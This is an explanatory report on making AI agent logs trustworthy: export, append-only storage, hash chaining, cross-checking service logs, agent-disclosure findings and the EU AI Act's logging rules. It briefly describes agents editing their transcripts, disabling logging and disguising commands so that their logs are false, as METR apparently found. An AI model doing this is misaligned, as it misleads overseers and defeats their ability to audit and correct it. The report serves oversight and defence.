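An agent that can edit files on a user's computer may also be able to edit the transcripts stored there. Auto mode's default rules require its checking model to block attempts to disable logging, but the model misses some forbidden actions. It is safer to send the log to a system where the agent can't change it.

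When Claude Code's event export is on, it sends events every five seconds by default, so an agent that altered its local transcript a minute later could not change the events already sent. An administrator can lock the destination to prevent developers from redirecting the events, but must also lock the export setting to prevent them from turning the export off. Codex ignores logging settings in a project's own files, so a downloaded project can't use them to redirect the log.

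The storage system should also be append-only, meaning programs can add entries but not change or delete old ones. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes its compliance logs as immutable files, each covering a set period.

Companies can make tampering easier to detect by linking the entries. The logging software calculates a short fingerprint, h, for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

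hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

It is practically impossible to find two inputs for which the function H gives the same result. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and therefore every later one. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

None of this helps if the entry was false when the software wrote it. Some of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries because the agents had disguised their commands. The company can guard against this by comparing the agent's log with the log of the service the agent acted on. If, for example, the mail service recorded 212 deletions and the agent's log contains 200, someone has to explain the other 12.

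This comparison is easier if the agent has its own account. Claude Code doesn't use a separate account, so its log attributes every action to the developer who started the session. If the mail service also records only the developer's account, the 12 deletions could have been the developer's rather than the agent's.

### What other products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten showed detailed traces of their actions along with their reasoning, and six showed summarized reasoning without detailed traces. Twelve either provided no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. For many agents sold to businesses, it was unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

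The last group includes products designed to work unattended. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and five similar products can start work when an email arrives or a database changes.

The researchers didn't test the products, so some agents may keep logs that their makers haven't described publicly. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The index is therefore better evidence of what a customer can find out before buying than of what the products record. Even a trace that a user can see on screen may not be stored.

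The index also lists 21 of the 30 agents as having no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses. A website owner who checked the site's log after an incident might see only what looked like a human visitor.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. This gives the website's owner evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's log.

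### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works after release. The Act lists specific log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doesn't explicitly require an agent's logs to record the instruction in force, the reason for an approval or a way to undo the action.

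Two other articles specify how long to keep the logs. Article 19 applies to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26(6) applies to deployers, which use it in their work. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

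Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. High-risk systems include safety components and products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III lists the other high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to a National Law Review summary. An agent that sorts job applications would normally be high-risk, but one that archives newsletters or edits code normally would not. Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and the list doesn't mention spam filters.

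An employer can't avoid these duties by using a general-purpose agent. Under Article 25, an organization that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. A company that set up an office agent to reject job applicants could therefore become responsible for the agent's logging capabilities, even though another company built it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The leasing industry association Leaseurope reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products.

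By then, some default retention periods will be too short for high-risk uses. Suppose an agent rejects a job applicant on March 1, 2028, and the applicant challenges the decision in July. A log kept for 30 days would be deleted by the end of March, but the Act requires the employer to keep it until September 1. Even a 180-day retention period would end on August 28, four days too early.

It is less clear whether a provider can leave logging off by default. A system that records events only after an administrator turns logging on is technically able to record them, as Article 12 requires. But if nobody turns it on, there are no logs to keep under Articles 19 and 26(6). A regulator could reasonably object that this defeats the rule's purpose.

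The logging articles don't give the rejected applicant access to the log. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and the employer might need the log to provide one.

### Unfinished standards

Technical standards are meant to specify what a log should contain. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in AI systems and is designed for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. A European standard, EN 18229-1, refers to it and connects it to the AI Act.

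Under the draft of EN 18229-1, companies would use risk management to decide which events to log, according to the German technical association VDE. The draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. For an agent, a new model would presumably be an internal change and a new user an external one. The draft also covers events that deployers need for their own monitoring.

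Neither standard was final when Smith (2026) described them in June in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, and EN 18229-1 was only at the stage where national bodies comment on it. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives 2026 as the international standard's planned year and lists the European version as a final draft.

The European standard has more legal weight because companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. This presumption begins only when the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal. Until then, a company that builds a hiring agent must decide for itself which events to log and be ready to justify its choice to a regulator.
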